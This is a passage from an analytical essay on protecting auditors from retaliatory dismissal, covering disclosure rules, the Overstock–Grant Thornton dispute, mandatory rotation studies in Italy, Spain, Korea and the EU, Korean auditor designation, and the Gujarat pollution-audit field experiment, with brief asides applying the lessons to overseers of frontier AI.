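The EU restricts the dismissal itself. *Directive 2006/43/EC* (European Union, 2006), as consolidated in March 2026 (European Union, 2026), requires member states to ensure that companies dismiss auditors only on "proper grounds". A difference of opinion over accounting treatments or audit procedures does not qualify. Britain has kept this exclusion only for cases where the regulator or a group of shareholders asks a court to remove the auditor.

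| | United States | United Kingdom (listed companies, banks, insurers) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains the departure | The company, and the auditor says whether it agrees | The auditor, and the company too if the auditor leaves mid-term | Both, if the auditor leaves mid-term |
| Who receives the explanation | The public | Shareholders, the audit regulator and the companies register | The audit regulator |
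| Must anyone give reasons? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a company dismiss its auditor over an accounting disagreement? | Yes | Yes, by a shareholder vote | No |

The EU directive doesn't list the proper grounds for dismissing an auditor, which weakens what looks like the strongest protection. A company that resents an adverse judgment can cite high fees or slow service, and the auditor then has to show that these weren't the real reasons.

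The EU rule also doesn't oblige a company to reappoint its auditor when the term ends. In Vanstraelen's Belgian study, companies were more likely to switch at that point if the auditor had issued the going-concern opinion in the final year. A ban on mid-term dismissal lowers the added risk of removal much more for an auditor who speaks up early in the term than for one who speaks up just before the company decides on renewal.

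### Overstock and Grant Thornton

Overstock.com, an American internet retailer, dismissed two auditors in 2009, starting with PwC early in the year. Overstock's filing mentioned that PwC had discussed a serious weakness in the company's internal controls in 2008, which Overstock had since fixed. Proxy Partisans' *PwC is out as Overstock's auditor* (2009) observed that this disclosure did little to explain the split. In its letter to the SEC, PwC simply agreed with what the company had written.

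The break with its successor, Grant Thornton, was much more public. Overstock had overpaid a supplier by about $785,000 and recorded the refund as a reduction in its costs in early 2009. Grant Thornton decided that Overstock should have recorded the money as an asset in 2008, which meant correcting the accounts for that year and the first two quarters of 2009. Overstock's audit committee dismissed the firm on November 13, and the company published third-quarter accounts that no auditor had finished reviewing. Overstock stated in its Form 8-K that Grant Thornton had revised an earlier position on the refund.

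Grant Thornton (2009) wrote to the SEC on November 20 that it did not agree with Overstock's statements about it. In passages quoted by the accounting news site Going Concern in *Grant Thornton*, the firm denied having revised its position and said that, during its unfinished review, it had advised Overstock to tell investors not to rely on the accounts for the first two quarters. In another passage, quoted by Sequence Inc. (2009), the firm said that other problems that could affect those accounts were still unresolved when Overstock dismissed it.

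Patrick Byrne, Overstock's chief executive, called Grant Thornton's account of the refund a falsehood. Accounting Today's *Overstock CEO Escalates Battle with Grant Thornton* reports Byrne's claim that the firm's local partner had described the treatment as "not unreasonable" on October 14. Byrne said the firm reversed itself only after the SEC questioned the treatment in a November 3 letter. In a reply quoted in Going Concern's *Patrick Byrne*, he also said that the advice about the first two quarters arrived later on November 13, after the dismissal.

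If the advice came before the dismissal, Overstock dismissed an auditor who had just told it that its published accounts were unreliable. If the dismissal came first, as Byrne said, the advice can't have caused it, although the quarrel over the refund still could have.

Overstock later restated its accounts, and Going Concern's *Winners and Losers in the Overstock Restatement* counted Grant Thornton among the winners. The next auditor, KPMG, found the company's internal controls insufficient, according to Going Concern's *Overstock.com Turns a Profit*. These events support Grant Thornton's position on the accounting, but they don't settle whether the firm changed its mind. Even Going Concern, which sided with Grant Thornton, assumed that it had.

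Overstock dismissed Grant Thornton despite the prospect of a hostile letter, but the letter warned investors about the accounts before Overstock corrected them. If Byrne's story is accurate, Grant Thornton became stricter because a regulator had started asking questions. In the decision rule, that would raise L, the auditor's loss from staying silent, and would have little to do with the rules on dismissal.

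### What companies admit

Few companies volunteer much about why they dismissed their auditor. About a fifth of the companies in Lennox's American sample gave a reason, and Nwaeze found a reported disagreement in 7% of dismissals after going-concern opinions.

A company can also disclose a disagreement with its auditor but deny that it led to the dismissal. Suffolk Bancorp, a bank holding company, dismissed Grant Thornton in January 2012, after its financial year had ended but before the auditor had reported. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* reports that the company disclosed a disagreement over how to calculate part of its allowance for bad loans, but said this was not the reason for the dismissal. That may well be true, but investors have no way to check.

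Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens, two accounting researchers, tested whether such disclosures help investors. They examined about 1,400 dismissals and found that companies that disclosed a disagreement or another concern of the auditor's were no more likely than others to restate their accounts later, according to *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (Roddel, 2021). Burks thinks the disclosures have no predictive value because companies make them so rarely and inconsistently, despite the legal requirement. If so, the rule may mostly embarrass the companies that disclose candidly.

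This is good evidence that the disclosures are uninformative, but weaker evidence that the rule doesn't deter anyone. A company with a serious dispute might keep its auditor to avoid having to report the dispute, and it would then not appear in a sample of dismissals.

Still, the deterrent is far from complete. Desai and colleagues found more auditor switching after going-concern opinions, even though American companies were subject to Item 304 throughout those years. It is hard to say how much more switching there would be without the rule. Lennox found successful opinion shopping in both Britain and the United States, but the two countries differed in more than their disclosure rules, so that finding doesn't settle the question.

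### The date tells investors more than the explanation

Burks and Stevens found that the timing of a dismissal is a better warning sign. Companies usually settle on an auditor early in the financial year, so a dismissal after the second quarter means the company changed its mind within months. Restatements were roughly 40% more likely after these late dismissals. If 10% of companies would otherwise restate, about 14% would after a late dismissal, so most late dismissals still aren't followed by a restatement. According to Roddel (2017), in *Investors*, an earlier version of the study found a much larger effect, a doubling of the odds of a restatement.

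The researchers attribute the pattern to conflicts that companies don't disclose. In their abstract, which Marsh reproduces in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, they reject the rival explanation that a new auditor who arrives late has too little time to do the job well. *Does the Timing of Auditor Changes Affect Audit Quality?* gives that explanation some support. It found more misstatements when companies hired a new auditor in the fourth quarter or later, but not when they hired one earlier. Rushed audits could therefore explain part of the trouble after very late dismissals, but they are a less natural explanation for the trouble after third-quarter dismissals, which leave the successor more time.

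The study that describes the Suffolk case found that companies that switched auditors later in the year disclosed fewer adverse events, even though they were riskier. Their share prices also did worse around the switch. Investors seem to infer trouble from the timing, although these companies may be releasing other bad news at the same time.

Her, Howard and Son (2019), in *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk*, instead called a departure "planned" if it came after the audit report but before the shareholders' meeting, and "abrupt" if it came at any other time. In American data from 2003 to 2014, companies with abrupt departures were more likely to have weak internal controls and to lose their stock exchange listing the following year, and investors treated them as riskier. Abrupt departures also included more resignations, so investors may have been reacting partly to auditors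 who chose to leave.

This is less reassuring than it sounds for an auditor worried about retaliation, because a company can dismiss its auditor soon after an audit report with a going-concern opinion and still be within the "planned" window, when investors are least suspicious. Timing is more useful for identifying companies that remove an auditor before it can report. After an opinion is published, investors have to rely on the Form 8-K's mention of the going-concern paragraph, which they had probably already read.

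### Why auditors leave quietly

A dismissed auditor has little to gain from a public fight with its former client. The fight won't bring back the client's fees, and it may put off other companies. Cowle and Rowe found that strict audit offices attract fewer new clients, which suggests that this risk is a reasonable concern. Grant Thornton declined to discuss Overstock with Accounting Today, citing a policy of not commenting on client work beyond what the SEC requires.

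An American auditor can also easily avoid revealing anything in its letter, because it only has to state whether it agrees with the company's account. If that account is short and accurate, an honest auditor will agree with it. An AI evaluator's public statement about its working conditions, or a departing director's letter, would have the same weakness if it only responded to what the company had written. A British auditor has to give the reasons itself, which is harder to evade, but it can truthfully write that "the company put the audit out to tender" and leave out the quarrel that led to the tender.

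A company and its auditor can also agree on how to describe the departure. Burks and Stevens regard a resignation as a clear sign of accounting problems or a risky audit, and a dismissal as more ambiguous. An American company whose auditor wants to leave therefore has reason to dismiss the auditor first, and the auditor may not object. In the EU, by contrast, a company without proper grounds for a dismissal would rather have the auditor resign. The duty to explain resignations to the regulator limits this, provided that the regulator asks questions when both sides give the same bland explanation.

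Burks and Stevens suggest that the SEC and the PCAOB should routinely ask companies why they dismissed their auditors, since repeated changes to the disclosure rule have not made companies more forthcoming. The SEC already sends companies letters about their accounts and later publishes the replies. In 2010 it asked a small company, Blue Wave Group, why it had dismissed its auditor. The company answered that the auditor had misled it about its expertise and had assigned it a main contact who was still in school. Blue Wave had reasons to blame the auditor, but its reply gave investors specific claims that they could check and the auditor could dispute.

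## Does mandatory rotation protect auditors?

Mandatory rotation requires an auditor to leave a client by a set date, which lowers R in the decision rule. Supporters expect this to make auditors stricter and hope a new auditor will question things the old one had come to accept. Audit firms have mostly opposed the idea because each change loses what the old auditor had learned about the client.

### Firm rotation, partner rotation and guaranteed terms

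Under firm rotation, a company must replace its audit firm after a fixed number of years. Partner rotation only requires the audit firm to put a different partner in charge, so the firm keeps the client and the fees. Under a guaranteed term, which researchers call mandatory retention, the company must keep its auditor for a minimum period, such as three years, unless it has a serious reason for dismissal.

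Firm rotation does not stop the company from dismissing the auditor early. A guaranteed term lowers d while it lasts, although the auditor may soften its opinions in the hope of reappointment. Partner rotation reduces how much the individual partner could lose, but not how much the firm could lose.

Suppose a client is worth 1 a year to its auditor, and the law limits the relationship to ten years. The table shows what the auditor would lose if the client dismissed it after a given year's opinion. The thresholds use the earlier numbers (L = 10, F = 1 and d = 0.5).

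| Opinion given in | Benefit still at stake (R) | Threshold for speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 8 | 45% |
| Year 5 | 5 | 32% |
| Year 9 | 1 | 14% |
| Year 10 | 0 | 9% |

Mandatory rotation gives little protection to an auditor who finds a problem in year 2, and in Nwaeze's data, about half of the dismissals after going-concern opinions came within the auditor's first four years.

A shorter limit helps only a little, because audit firms would adjust their fees. In the earlier low-balling example, a firm that expected to stay for six years lost $50,000 if the client dismissed it after the first year. With a three-year limit, competition would set the fee at $120,000 a year, and the firm would lose $40,000 on the first audit and recover it over the next two. Halving the expected relationship therefore cuts the loss from a dismissal after the first year by only a fifth.

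A guaranteed term with no reappointment would go further. If the client can neither dismiss the auditor early nor keep it on afterwards, the auditor has no future fees from that client to protect in any year.

### Italy's three terms

Italy adopted firm rotation in 1975, and the rule took effect for all listed companies in the mid-1980s. A company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. The auditor therefore had six more years of fees at stake during its first term, three during its second and none during its third. With the numbers above, the threshold for speaking would fall from 36% to 23% and then to 9%.

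Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, looked for this pattern in 1,184 annual records from 171 companies between 1985 and 2004. They compared each company's working capital, which includes unsold stock and unpaid customer bills, with the amount its sales would normally require. An unexplained excess can indicate inflated profits, for example if a company assigns value to stock it will never sell. This excess was lower by 1.2% of sales in the auditor's third term than in its first. Companies also recognised losses sooner in the third term.

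This fits the idea that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient. But an auditor in its third term also knows the client better, and the researchers got a similar result when they counted years instead of terms, which fits gradual learning too. They also left out companies that never reached a forced change of auditor. Most Italian companies kept their auditor for the full nine years, but a threat of dismissal is most likely to have mattered at those that didn't.

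In 2006 Italy replaced the three terms with a single nine-year appointment. Auditors no longer needed to please the client to be renewed, but the study's data end in 2004, so they can't show whether auditors became stricter in their early years.

### The Spanish rule that nobody had to follow

No Spanish company ever had to change auditors under the country's mandatory rotation rule, as Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues show in *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain*. A 1988 law set terms of three to nine years and allowed dismissal only for "fair cause", which it did not define. The first forced changes were due in 1997, but parliament repealed the limit in 1995. Opponents of rotation have still often cited Spain as a country that tried it and gave up.

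The repeal seems to have had more to do with politics than with experience of auditing. The governing Socialists lost their majority in 1993 and depended on a Catalan party that opposed rotation. According to the Spanish press, the Socialists agreed to drop the rule in return for support on a bill about employee-owned companies. The head of the audit regulator publicly disagreed with the repeal. In 2002, however, the president of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants told the US Congress that Spain had dropped rotation after concluding that rotation didn't achieve its goals.

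Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) compared Spanish going-concern opinions from 1991 to 1994, when auditors still expected the limit to apply, with those from 1995 to 2000. *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* (2024) reports that they found no significant change. This is weak evidence against rotation because an auditor appointed in 1988 could still expect two to five more years of fees during the first period. The rule had therefore not yet removed most of the reward for pleasing the client.

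### South Korea tries one rule, then both

South Korea introduced guaranteed terms and firm rotation at different times, which makes it easier to tell their effects apart. Companies on the main stock exchange had to keep their auditors for three years from 1997, and companies on the smaller KOSDAQ exchange from 2002. In 2006 the government added a six-year limit for all listed companies and counted the years that auditors had already served. The legislature voted in 2009 to abolish the limit from 2011. (The regulator could also assign auditors to some suspect companies, which is a separate measure.)

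The guaranteed term seems to have helped. Bae and colleagues (2006) found that auditors gave more unfavourable opinions after it began and that companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. *The Effects of Regulated Auditor Tenure on Opinion Shopping* applied Lennox's method to 12,867 annual records from 2000 to 2009. Companies under the guaranteed term were about 14 percentage points less likely to choose an auditor in a way that fitted the pattern of opinion shopping. The six-year limit then raised the likelihood by about 14 points, cancelling the improvement.

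One possible reason is that a company can use a required change to find a more lenient auditor without alerting investors, since the law would have forced a change anyway. Competition for clients also increased after 2006, which may have made audit firms more willing to please them.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The rise under rotation was only marginally significant after the researchers adjusted for general changes from year to year, and the only companies without a guaranteed term were those on KOSDAQ in 2000 and 2001. As described earlier, a company can also meet their definition of shopping just by keeping its auditor. The result did hold among companies that were free to keep their auditor, which is reassuring.

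Other Korean studies found little benefit from the six-year limit. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett) compared audits before and after the limit took effect and found that hours and fees rose but quality did not improve. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017) found that audits were generally better when the auditor had worked with the company for longer. Investors may still have seen a benefit, since Kim and colleagues (2019) found that companies could raise share capital more cheaply under rotation.

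Vanstraelen (2000) found that auditors in Belgium, who also have three-year terms, were more likely to give unfavourable opinions in the last year of a term. If hope of renewal were their main influence, they would probably not become stricter just before the client decides whether to keep them, unless some already knew they were leaving.

### Changing only the partner

American listed companies can keep the same audit firm indefinitely, but the firm has to change the lead partner every five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, studies this rule using confidential data from the PCAOB. According to CPA Practice Advisor, the data cover 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 forced changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. The researchers found no evidence that audits got worse, on average, as a partner's term went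 on, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

Fees fell and hours rose after a change of partner, and both trends reversed over the new partner's term. So the firm earns less per hour at first and more later, much as it would with a new client. The audit firms also prepared by having the next partner "shadow" the current one. An earlier version, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), found that changes of audit firm caused more disruption than scheduled changes of partner.

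Partner rotation may improve audits more where outside penalties are weaker. Firth and colleagues (2012) found that in China it improved audit quality for companies in regions with weak legal institutions, while firm rotation had no clear benefit. But most of the firm changes in that study weren't caused by a periodic limit, so the comparison is weak evidence about firm rotation under such a limit.

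Horton and colleagues (2020) found that when partners already rotate, firm rotation had no additional effect on the accounts or on how investors responded to reported earnings. Pettinicchio (2020) notes in *Empirical evidence* that using both could bring fresh eyes more often, but could also discourage auditors from learning about a client they will soon lose.

### The European Union's ten-year limit

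The European Commission proposed in 2011 that companies should change audit firms every six to nine years. The European Parliament debated a limit of 25 years in 2012, according to ICAS's *What do we know about mandatory audit firm rotation?*. The resulting rule, Article 17 of Regulation 537/2014, limits an audit firm to ten years with a listed company, bank or insurer, followed by a four-year break. Countries may extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites public bids for the audit, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. By 2022, 18 of the 30 European countries in one survey allowed an extension for public bids.

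*10 años de rotación obligatoria de firmas de auditoría en la UE* (Alvarado and Carrera, 2025) covers 53 companies that had belonged to Spain's main share index, the IBEX 35. About 6.6% changed auditors each year from 1991 to 2016, compared with 11.5% each year from 2017 to 2023. Of the 48 changes from 2013 onwards, only two were strictly compulsory. Most companies switched before their deadline, perhaps to avoid looking for an auditor at the same time as everyone else.

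The limit evidently made companies change auditors more often, but this doesn't show that auditors became more independent. A company can still choose when to leave before the deadline, so its auditor knows that a bad opinion might make it leave sooner. Alvarado and Carrera did not measure the quality of the audits. Many contracts also did not reach their limit until June 2026, after the study's data ended.

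The study found that audit fees did not change significantly when companies switched auditors, and that the four biggest firms continued to dominate the market, although clients moved between them. Deloitte audited 16 companies in the index in 2013 and only five in 2023. Willekens and colleagues (2019) found that the biggest firms lost some market share in countries that applied the EU limit strictly, but not in those that applied it loosely.

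*Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* (Basioudis, Cuellar Fernández and García Lacalle, 2024) studied a wider group of Spanish companies and found that new auditors offered significant discounts even when the change was compulsory, which suggests that low-balling continues under mandatory rotation.

### Errors at the start and effort at the end

The main objection to firm rotation is that new auditors make more mistakes. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found that American companies that went bankrupt were less likely to have received a going-concern opinion if their auditor was new. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in an auditor's first three years. *Evidencia empírica sobre el efecto de la duración del contrato* (Ruiz Barbadillo, Gómez Aguilar and Carrera Pena, 2006) found that auditors of distressed Spanish companies gave fewer going-concern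 opinions early in their contracts, but did not give significantly fewer when contracts were long.

These studies can't separate the effect of not knowing the client well from the effect of fearing its loss, because a new auditor knows least about the client and also has the most future income to lose. A guaranteed term would help with the fear, but the auditor would still need time or extra work to learn about the client. Firm rotation makes both problems more common by creating more new auditors. If every company kept its auditor up to the limit, half of all audits would fall in an auditor's first three years under a six-year limit, compared with 30% under a ten-year limit and 15% under a 20-year limit.

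Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, measured some of these effects in Italy. According to Zanella's *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule*, new auditors worked 17% more hours and charged 16% less than in continuing audits, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Later fees more than made up for the discount, so companies paid more overall. Despite the extra hours, the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after rotation than in later years.

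An outgoing auditor may also lose interest. Italian auditors charged about 7% more in their final year but didn't reduce their effort. But Aier and colleagues report that Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013) found that auditors' hours in South Korea dropped significantly in the last year before a forced change, and found no significant improvement in quality.

A study by Aier and colleagues of voluntary auditor changes in the United States between 2001 and 2009 also suggests that audit quality drops at the end of an auditor's tenure. They matched each company that was about to change auditors with one that looked equally likely to change but did not. The accounts that departing auditors approved were 5.1 percentage points more likely to need correction later. Departing auditors also charged about 7% more and were 3.7 percentage points more likely to issue a going-concern opinion. Aier and colleagues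 suggest that these auditors charged more for less work and issued the extra going-concern opinions to protect themselves against lawsuits.

Aier and colleagues regard the extra warnings as false alarms because all the companies survived into the next year, but the sample included only companies that did. The later corrections are harder to dismiss. But companies that part with their auditors voluntarily may have messier accounts than the matching could capture, and a scheduled departure might not have the same effect.

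Laboratory evidence is more favorable to rotation. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001) found that people playing the auditor were less willing to issue biased reports when the rules required rotation. But switching auditors had little downside in their experiment, so it could show the gain in independence but not the loss of knowledge about the client.

### Why the United States decided against it

The PCAOB asked for comments on firm rotation in 2011 and held public hearings the following year. It worried that auditors were protecting a stream of fees that could last indefinitely. It also argued that an auditor would be more careful if it knew that a competitor would soon take over and review its work. On that argument, rotation raises L in the decision rule as well as lowering R. One idea was to require rotation only after more than ten years.

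Opponents of firm rotation pointed to start-up costs and the poor record of new auditors. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates questions for Congress, had considered firm rotation in 1996 and 2003 without recommending it. Reid and Carcello (2017) found that American share prices fell on news that made rotation more likely, which suggests that investors expected the costs to exceed the benefits. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The bill never became law, but the PCAOB did not impose firm rotation, and the United States kept only partner rotation.

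The decision was reasonable on the evidence, although part of the case against rotation relied on the misreading of Spain. Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015), in *The audit mandatory rotation rule*, reviewed the experience of several countries and concluded that nobody had shown that the benefits outweighed the costs. An institute belonging to EY, one of the four biggest audit firms, published the review, but the Korean and Italian results support the same conclusion.

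### When there are few auditors to choose from

Rotation works best when a company has many competent replacements to choose from. If a large company will consider only the four biggest audit firms, the rotation rule excludes its current auditor, and the company may lose another candidate that already sells it services an auditor isn't allowed to provide. That would leave two firms, both of which know they are likely to be considered again.

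An auditor that expects to return also has a reason to stay on good terms with the client. Deloitte audited the Spanish group Abertis from 2004 to 2018, KPMG took over for four years, and Deloitte came back in 2023, just after the compulsory break. Alvarado and Carrera found only this one case, and it doesn't show that either firm softened its judgment. But if such returns became common, an auditor in year ten would still have something to gain from pleasing the client.

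Gietzmann and Sen (2002), whose model Cameran and colleagues summarise in their study of Italy's three terms, concluded that rotation is worth its cost only in markets where a few clients matter a great deal to each auditor. The temptation to please a client is strongest in such markets. But forced departures could also ruin a small firm. In Spain in 1995, 42% of audit firms had only one client, according to Carrera and colleagues, and such a firm would lose all its audit income unless it replaced that client in time.

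Where both overseers and clients are scarce, as in the evaluation of frontier AI, a guaranteed term is a better first step than frequent firm rotation. It protects the overseer in the early years, when it has the most to lose from removal, and it doesn't use up the small supply of replacements. The overseer can still change the person in charge from time to time, which seems to do little harm even if the gains are small. Making the term long and non-renewable would also remove the overseer's incentive to please the client near the end. But a company that has to keep its overseer for nine years has more reason to pick a lenient one.

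## Does it help when someone else hires, pays or dismisses the auditor?

A guaranteed term protects an auditor that already has the job, but the company still decides who gets it. If someone other than the managers made that decision, managers could neither pick a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one. The milder version of this remedy gives this power to the audit committee, while the stronger version gives it to a public body, which may also set the fee.

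### Audit committees

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committee of an American listed company directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. The auditor reports to the committee, which settles disagreements between the auditor and management. Committee members must be directors and can't accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. A company that breaks these rules can lose its stock exchange listing. But the committee is still part of the company, and the company still funds the auditor's fee.

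How much this protects auditors depends on the directors. Carcello and Neal (2003), in *Audit committee characteristics and auditor dismissals following new going-concern reports*, studied dismissals that followed new going-concern reports by the six biggest American audit firms between 1988 and 1999. Auditors were less likely to be dismissed when the audit committee's members were more independent, had more expertise in corporate governance and owned less of the company's stock. The last result makes sense, because a director with a large shareholding loses money when a going-concern report drives down the share price.

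These companies had chosen their own committees, so managers who tolerated criticism may have both appointed independent directors and kept their auditors. The study therefore can't show how much protection an auditor would gain if the law required the company to have an independent committee.

*Audit committee composition and auditor reporting*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Carcello and Neal, 2000), found that distressed companies were less likely to receive a going-concern report in 1994 if more of their audit committee members had ties to the company. Auditors may have withheld these reports because they expected such a committee to give them little protection from dismissal, or these companies may have hired more lenient auditors.

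Evidence from after the reform is mixed. *The role of audit committees in managing relationships with external auditors* used 2,393 observations and found fewer dismissals after unfavourable opinions, and fewer dismissals generally where committees were stronger. *Audit Committee Accounting Expertise and Audit Quality* found no significant link between a committee's accounting expertise and dismissals after going-concern reports. One possible reason is that the law made committees more alike, leaving researchers less to compare. The threat of dismissal didn't disappear, since the extra switching that Desai and colleagues found after going-concern opinions occurred after the reform.

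Managers also still have a say in who gets the job. In a field study, Fiolleau and colleagues found that managers strongly influenced the choice even though the committee formally made it (cited in Bae, Kallapur and Rho, 2013, *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*). This is probably because managers deal with the auditor far more often than the committee does. Competing audit firms tried to show that they shared the client's views and would be flexible. Lennox's evidence from the 1990s suggests that a committee may also fail to stop a dismissal it dislikes.

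### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea has twice changed who chooses companies' auditors. Until 1984, according to Bae and colleagues, the accountants' professional institute assigned auditors to all companies. Critics thought the audits were poor because auditors had no incentive to improve. The government then let companies choose their own auditors, and critics blamed poor audits on the new competition for clients. Since 1991, the financial regulator has chosen the auditors of some companies, a system known as auditor designation.

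The regulator originally designated auditors for companies whose managers seemed most likely to pressure an auditor. These included companies that had changed auditors for unacceptable reasons, had done badly in a review of their accounts, or had unusually high debts for their industry. To match companies with auditors, the regulator ranks audit firms by a score based mainly on size, ranks the companies by assets, and pairs the two lists from the top. A company can hardly predict which auditor it will get. The regulator decides each year whether to continue the designation, and it replaces the auditor after three years.

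Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found that companies whose auditor the regulator designated had lower discretionary accruals, meaning accruals that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain. This suggests that their managers had less freedom to inflate profits. Kim and Yi compared these companies only with companies that never had a designated auditor, which could differ from them in many other ways. Bae and colleagues reproduced the result, but it changed when they also compared each designated company with itself in years when it chose its own auditor.

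Bae and colleagues' study covered 8,618 annual records from 1993 to 2008. Designated auditors charged more, worked fewer hours and were no more likely to give an unfavourable opinion. Companies with designated auditors also had larger discretionary accruals, measured by size regardless of whether they raised or lowered profits.

This is stronger evidence against short designations than against outside appointment. More than half of the designations lasted only one year, and 53% of companies kept the designated auditor once they were free to choose, so the auditor still had future fees to protect. Results were similar for designations that lasted more than three years, where the auditor had to leave anyway. But there were only 64 of these, and the auditors couldn't have known at the start how long their designations would last. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor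 decisions* (2020), a quasi-experiment with Korean auditors, however, suggested that designation may restrain aggressive accounting.

### Designation for everyone, in turn

In 2017 South Korea revised its audit law and extended designation to companies that had done nothing suspicious. Under periodic designation, a listed company that has chosen its own auditor for six years in a row must accept the regulator's choice for the next three. By 2021, more than half of listed companies had a designated auditor, counting both kinds of designation, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

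The Korean Accounting Association evaluated the reforms for the government. Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform* reports that audit hours rose by 38% and fees by 84% between 2017 and 2021, but that the association found no clear improvement in audit quality. Designation doesn't account for the whole increase, because the same reforms also set standard audit hours and required audits of internal controls.

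In the evaluation, discretionary accruals fell in the year just before designation, while the auditor the company had chosen was still in place. Companies argued that the benefit therefore came from replacing auditors, not from who chose the new one. They may be right. The drop fits the decision rule well, because an upcoming replacement lowers R whoever chooses the new auditor.

Later evaluations disagree with each other:

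- *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구* (2025), which used data from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average under periodic designation. It rose where the previous auditor had served for at least six years.
- *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* (2025), published in the same issue of the same journal, found that quality improved and then fell after the designation ended. Designated auditors did no better than freely chosen ones with equal time at the client, unless they put in more effort.
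- Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found a link with better financial reporting, as measured by how much companies smoothed out their profits from year to year.

The finding about long-serving auditors may explain some of the disagreement. The six-year limit applies to how long a company has been free to choose its auditor, so a company that changed auditors last year may have to change again. It then pays for another new auditor to learn its business and gains little independence. Limiting designation to companies that have kept the same auditor for six years, as the first of these studies proposes, would avoid much of this waste.

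Companies complain most about cost. They have to pay the designated auditor and can't choose another, so the firm can charge more than it could in a competitive market. Asia Economy's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System* also describes complaints about uniform assignment and short audit cycles. Some companies say designated auditors are too cautious. The association's data couldn't show whether they are right, because auditors who correct more of a company's figures might be catching manipulation or just being conservative.

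Companies can also fear retaliation from their auditors. In Ji's *"Designated Audit Power Abuse" vs "Compliant Accounting Firms"*, an anonymous chief executive complains of greatly inflated fees for repeat audits and asks who would dare report an audit firm that could retaliate. This fear is understandable, because a company can lose its stock exchange listing if the auditor refuses to give an opinion. However, one anonymous complaint is no evidence that auditors do retaliate.

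The government has since loosened the system. A 2025 decree allows companies with excellent audit governance to defer designation for three years, according to Asia Economy's *"Auditor Designation Deferral" for Companies with Excellent Accounting and Audit Governance*. In July 2026, the regulator proposed letting mid-sized audit firms with good quality records audit large listed companies, as Asia Economy's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality* reports. This would give the regulator more firms to choose from and make a firm's size less important.

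### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much clearer evidence, because the factories that stayed under the old system were chosen at random and independent measurements showed whether the auditors reported truthfully.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution board. The scheme already had safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could revoke its certificate for false reports. But auditors and plants told researchers that an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which is less than it costs to take the measurements. Auditors were therefore probably making up some of the measurements.

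Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
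- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Plants in the old system reported paying 24,000 rupees on average.
- **Repeat measurements.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Payment for accuracy.** In the second year only, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats.

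Near the end, the colleges repeated readings at some plants in the old system without telling the auditors beforehand. About 56% of the repeat readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported nearly 85% as within them, so they falsely cleared about 29% of readings. They also tended to choose numbers that wouldn't stand out. For particles in boiler smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the repeats.

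The new system reduced false clearances by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which left a rate of about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limits at the plants they were randomly assigned to, so the improvement can't just reflect better auditors joining the new system.

Plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, a modest drop compared with the usual spread of readings. Most of the drop was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board punishes violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer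 than 10% of cases where it was up to 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system affect the average. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

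### Which part of the package worked?

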